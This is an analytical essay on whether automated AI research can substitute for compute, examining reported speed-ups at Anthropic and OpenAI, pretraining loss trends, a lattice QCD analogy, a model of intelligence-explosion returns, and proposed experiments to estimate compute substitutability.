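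Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, although its training compute was growing no faster than before. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute growth speeds up too. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

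A doubling of the research pace would be almost no guide to how far the acceleration could go. With fixed compute and ρ = 0, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much research labour, and the pace has no cap. With ρ = −0.2, doubling takes 4.5 times as much labour, and the cap is 32 times the original pace. With ρ = −0.4, it takes 5.2 times as much, and the cap is about 6 times the original pace. Nobody can measure research labour precisely enough to tell these cases apart from a doubling. Davidson draws a similar conclusion and calls later compute bottlenecks "still very plausible".

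AI may not have caused the doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, measured by Epoch's index of benchmark results. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trains with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

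This explanation is hard to dismiss while the evidence stays redacted. METR had seen that evidence and still thought AI was the more important cause, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers say they are very uncertain how to interpret it. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling at Anthropic is not evidence that AI labour can make up for a lack of compute.

### Faster-falling loss

OpenAI's training results show a much sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The figures cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

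If compute grows steadily and algorithms stay the same, a scaling law predicts that the loss falls more and more slowly, so something else must have changed for AI research to progress faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the speedup. If so, thinking by people or AI systems would be replacing compute.

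The acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. According to the company's president, Greg Brockman, a model from around March 2026, when the fall became steeper, combined two years of research. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human ideas and finally used the larger computers it already had. If so, much of the acceleration came from more compute and clearing the backlog, and it should fade. Training compute figures for a few more models would help to decide between the two explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

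Anthropic answered with its own data in December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also became steeper in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the values. The loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025. It then fell from 0.250 for a model released in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased one in November, which works out at more than twice the earlier rate. The real difference is probably smaller, because the April model had presumably existed for some time before its release.

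Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He says algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' ability in recent years, and he can imagine a company staying at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

This is strong evidence that better methods can replace compute in a training run, but weaker evidence that they can replace it in research. Finding those methods also takes compute, and may take a lot even when the final run needs little. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

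Loss also doesn't measure everything a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but 机器之心 reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference. The index has risen at far less than seven times its old rate, so whatever made OpenAI's loss fall faster has not yet made its models improve that much faster.

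### Does each gain only buy a harder problem?

Lattice QCD shows that better algorithms need not end a shortage of compute. Physicists used their faster algorithms to simulate lighter quarks, larger volumes and finer grids, and twenty years later they are still asking for faster machines. Halving the grid spacing takes roughly a hundred times as much computation.

AI companies face a similar calculation. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a hundredfold gain in training efficiency lowers the reducible part of the loss by 35%. A company could use the gain to train the same model with a hundredth of the compute, but its competitors would use it to train a better model.

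A more efficient AI model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and a more capable one does better research, so the next hundredfold gain could arrive sooner than the last. This is an important difference from lattice QCD, where better algorithms did not produce more physicists or make the existing ones cleverer.

Whether computing power would limit the loop depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose that training and running a model of any given ability took a hundredth of the computing power it takes now. The company could then run 100 times as many automated researchers. If experiments on models of today's size were enough, it could also run 100 times as many experiments. Research effort in the CES formula would then rise 100-fold whatever the value of ρ, because both inputs would grow by the same factor. If useful experiments had to grow in step with frontier models,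 the company could run no more of them than before, and with ρ = −0.2 research effort would rise only sixfold.

The second case is the lattice QCD pattern, and Whitfill and Wu include it in their near-frontier version. Kaplan's figures are mildly encouraging for the optimists, because if the largest training runs stop growing while a company keeps buying chips, it can run more near-frontier experiments. But he was writing about most Claude models, which may not include the largest.

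Diminishing returns can also stop the loop, even when there is enough compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the automated tasks, and greater capability lets AI take over more of the tasks. The paper shows that a lasting acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

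He estimates a return for each kind of progress. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done also doubles the effective amount of AI labour or, for capability, the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because each round of research adds more than enough capacity to keep the next round at the same pace, and slows down if it is below 1.

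| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency estimate of 1.07 is just above the boundary of 1. At that value, doubling cumulative research would multiply AI labour by 2.1. The multiple would be 1.4 at the bottom of the estimate's range and 5.7 at the top. When Tadepalli drew thousands of possible values for all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. The result depended mostly on how quickly efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

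His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so that 49% is not a forecast for a real company. He explicitly leaves out the compute for their experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder to achieve. The feedback makes AI different from lattice QCD, but on current estimates it is only about strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a modest shortage of experiments could leave it too weak to do so.

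### How to find out

Past spending is a weak guide because compute, staff and model sizes all grew together. Epoch AI has therefore proposed experiments to test how much AI research depends on compute. For example, a company could give similar teams the same research problem but different amounts of compute, and give some of them far more help from AI agents. If teams with many agents and little compute kept up with the others, the agents' work would be replacing compute. The company would then have to test the resulting ideas at full scale, since a method that works in a small run may do little for a large model.

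OpenAI came close to such a test by accident. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing time allocated to them in the affected training work fell by 59% over the following week. OpenAI reports that researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had useful experiments waiting for almost every chip that became free, as one would expect if compute is scarce. A company that recorded how much such teams learned before and after losing their chips could start to estimate ρ from AI research instead of from manufacturing.
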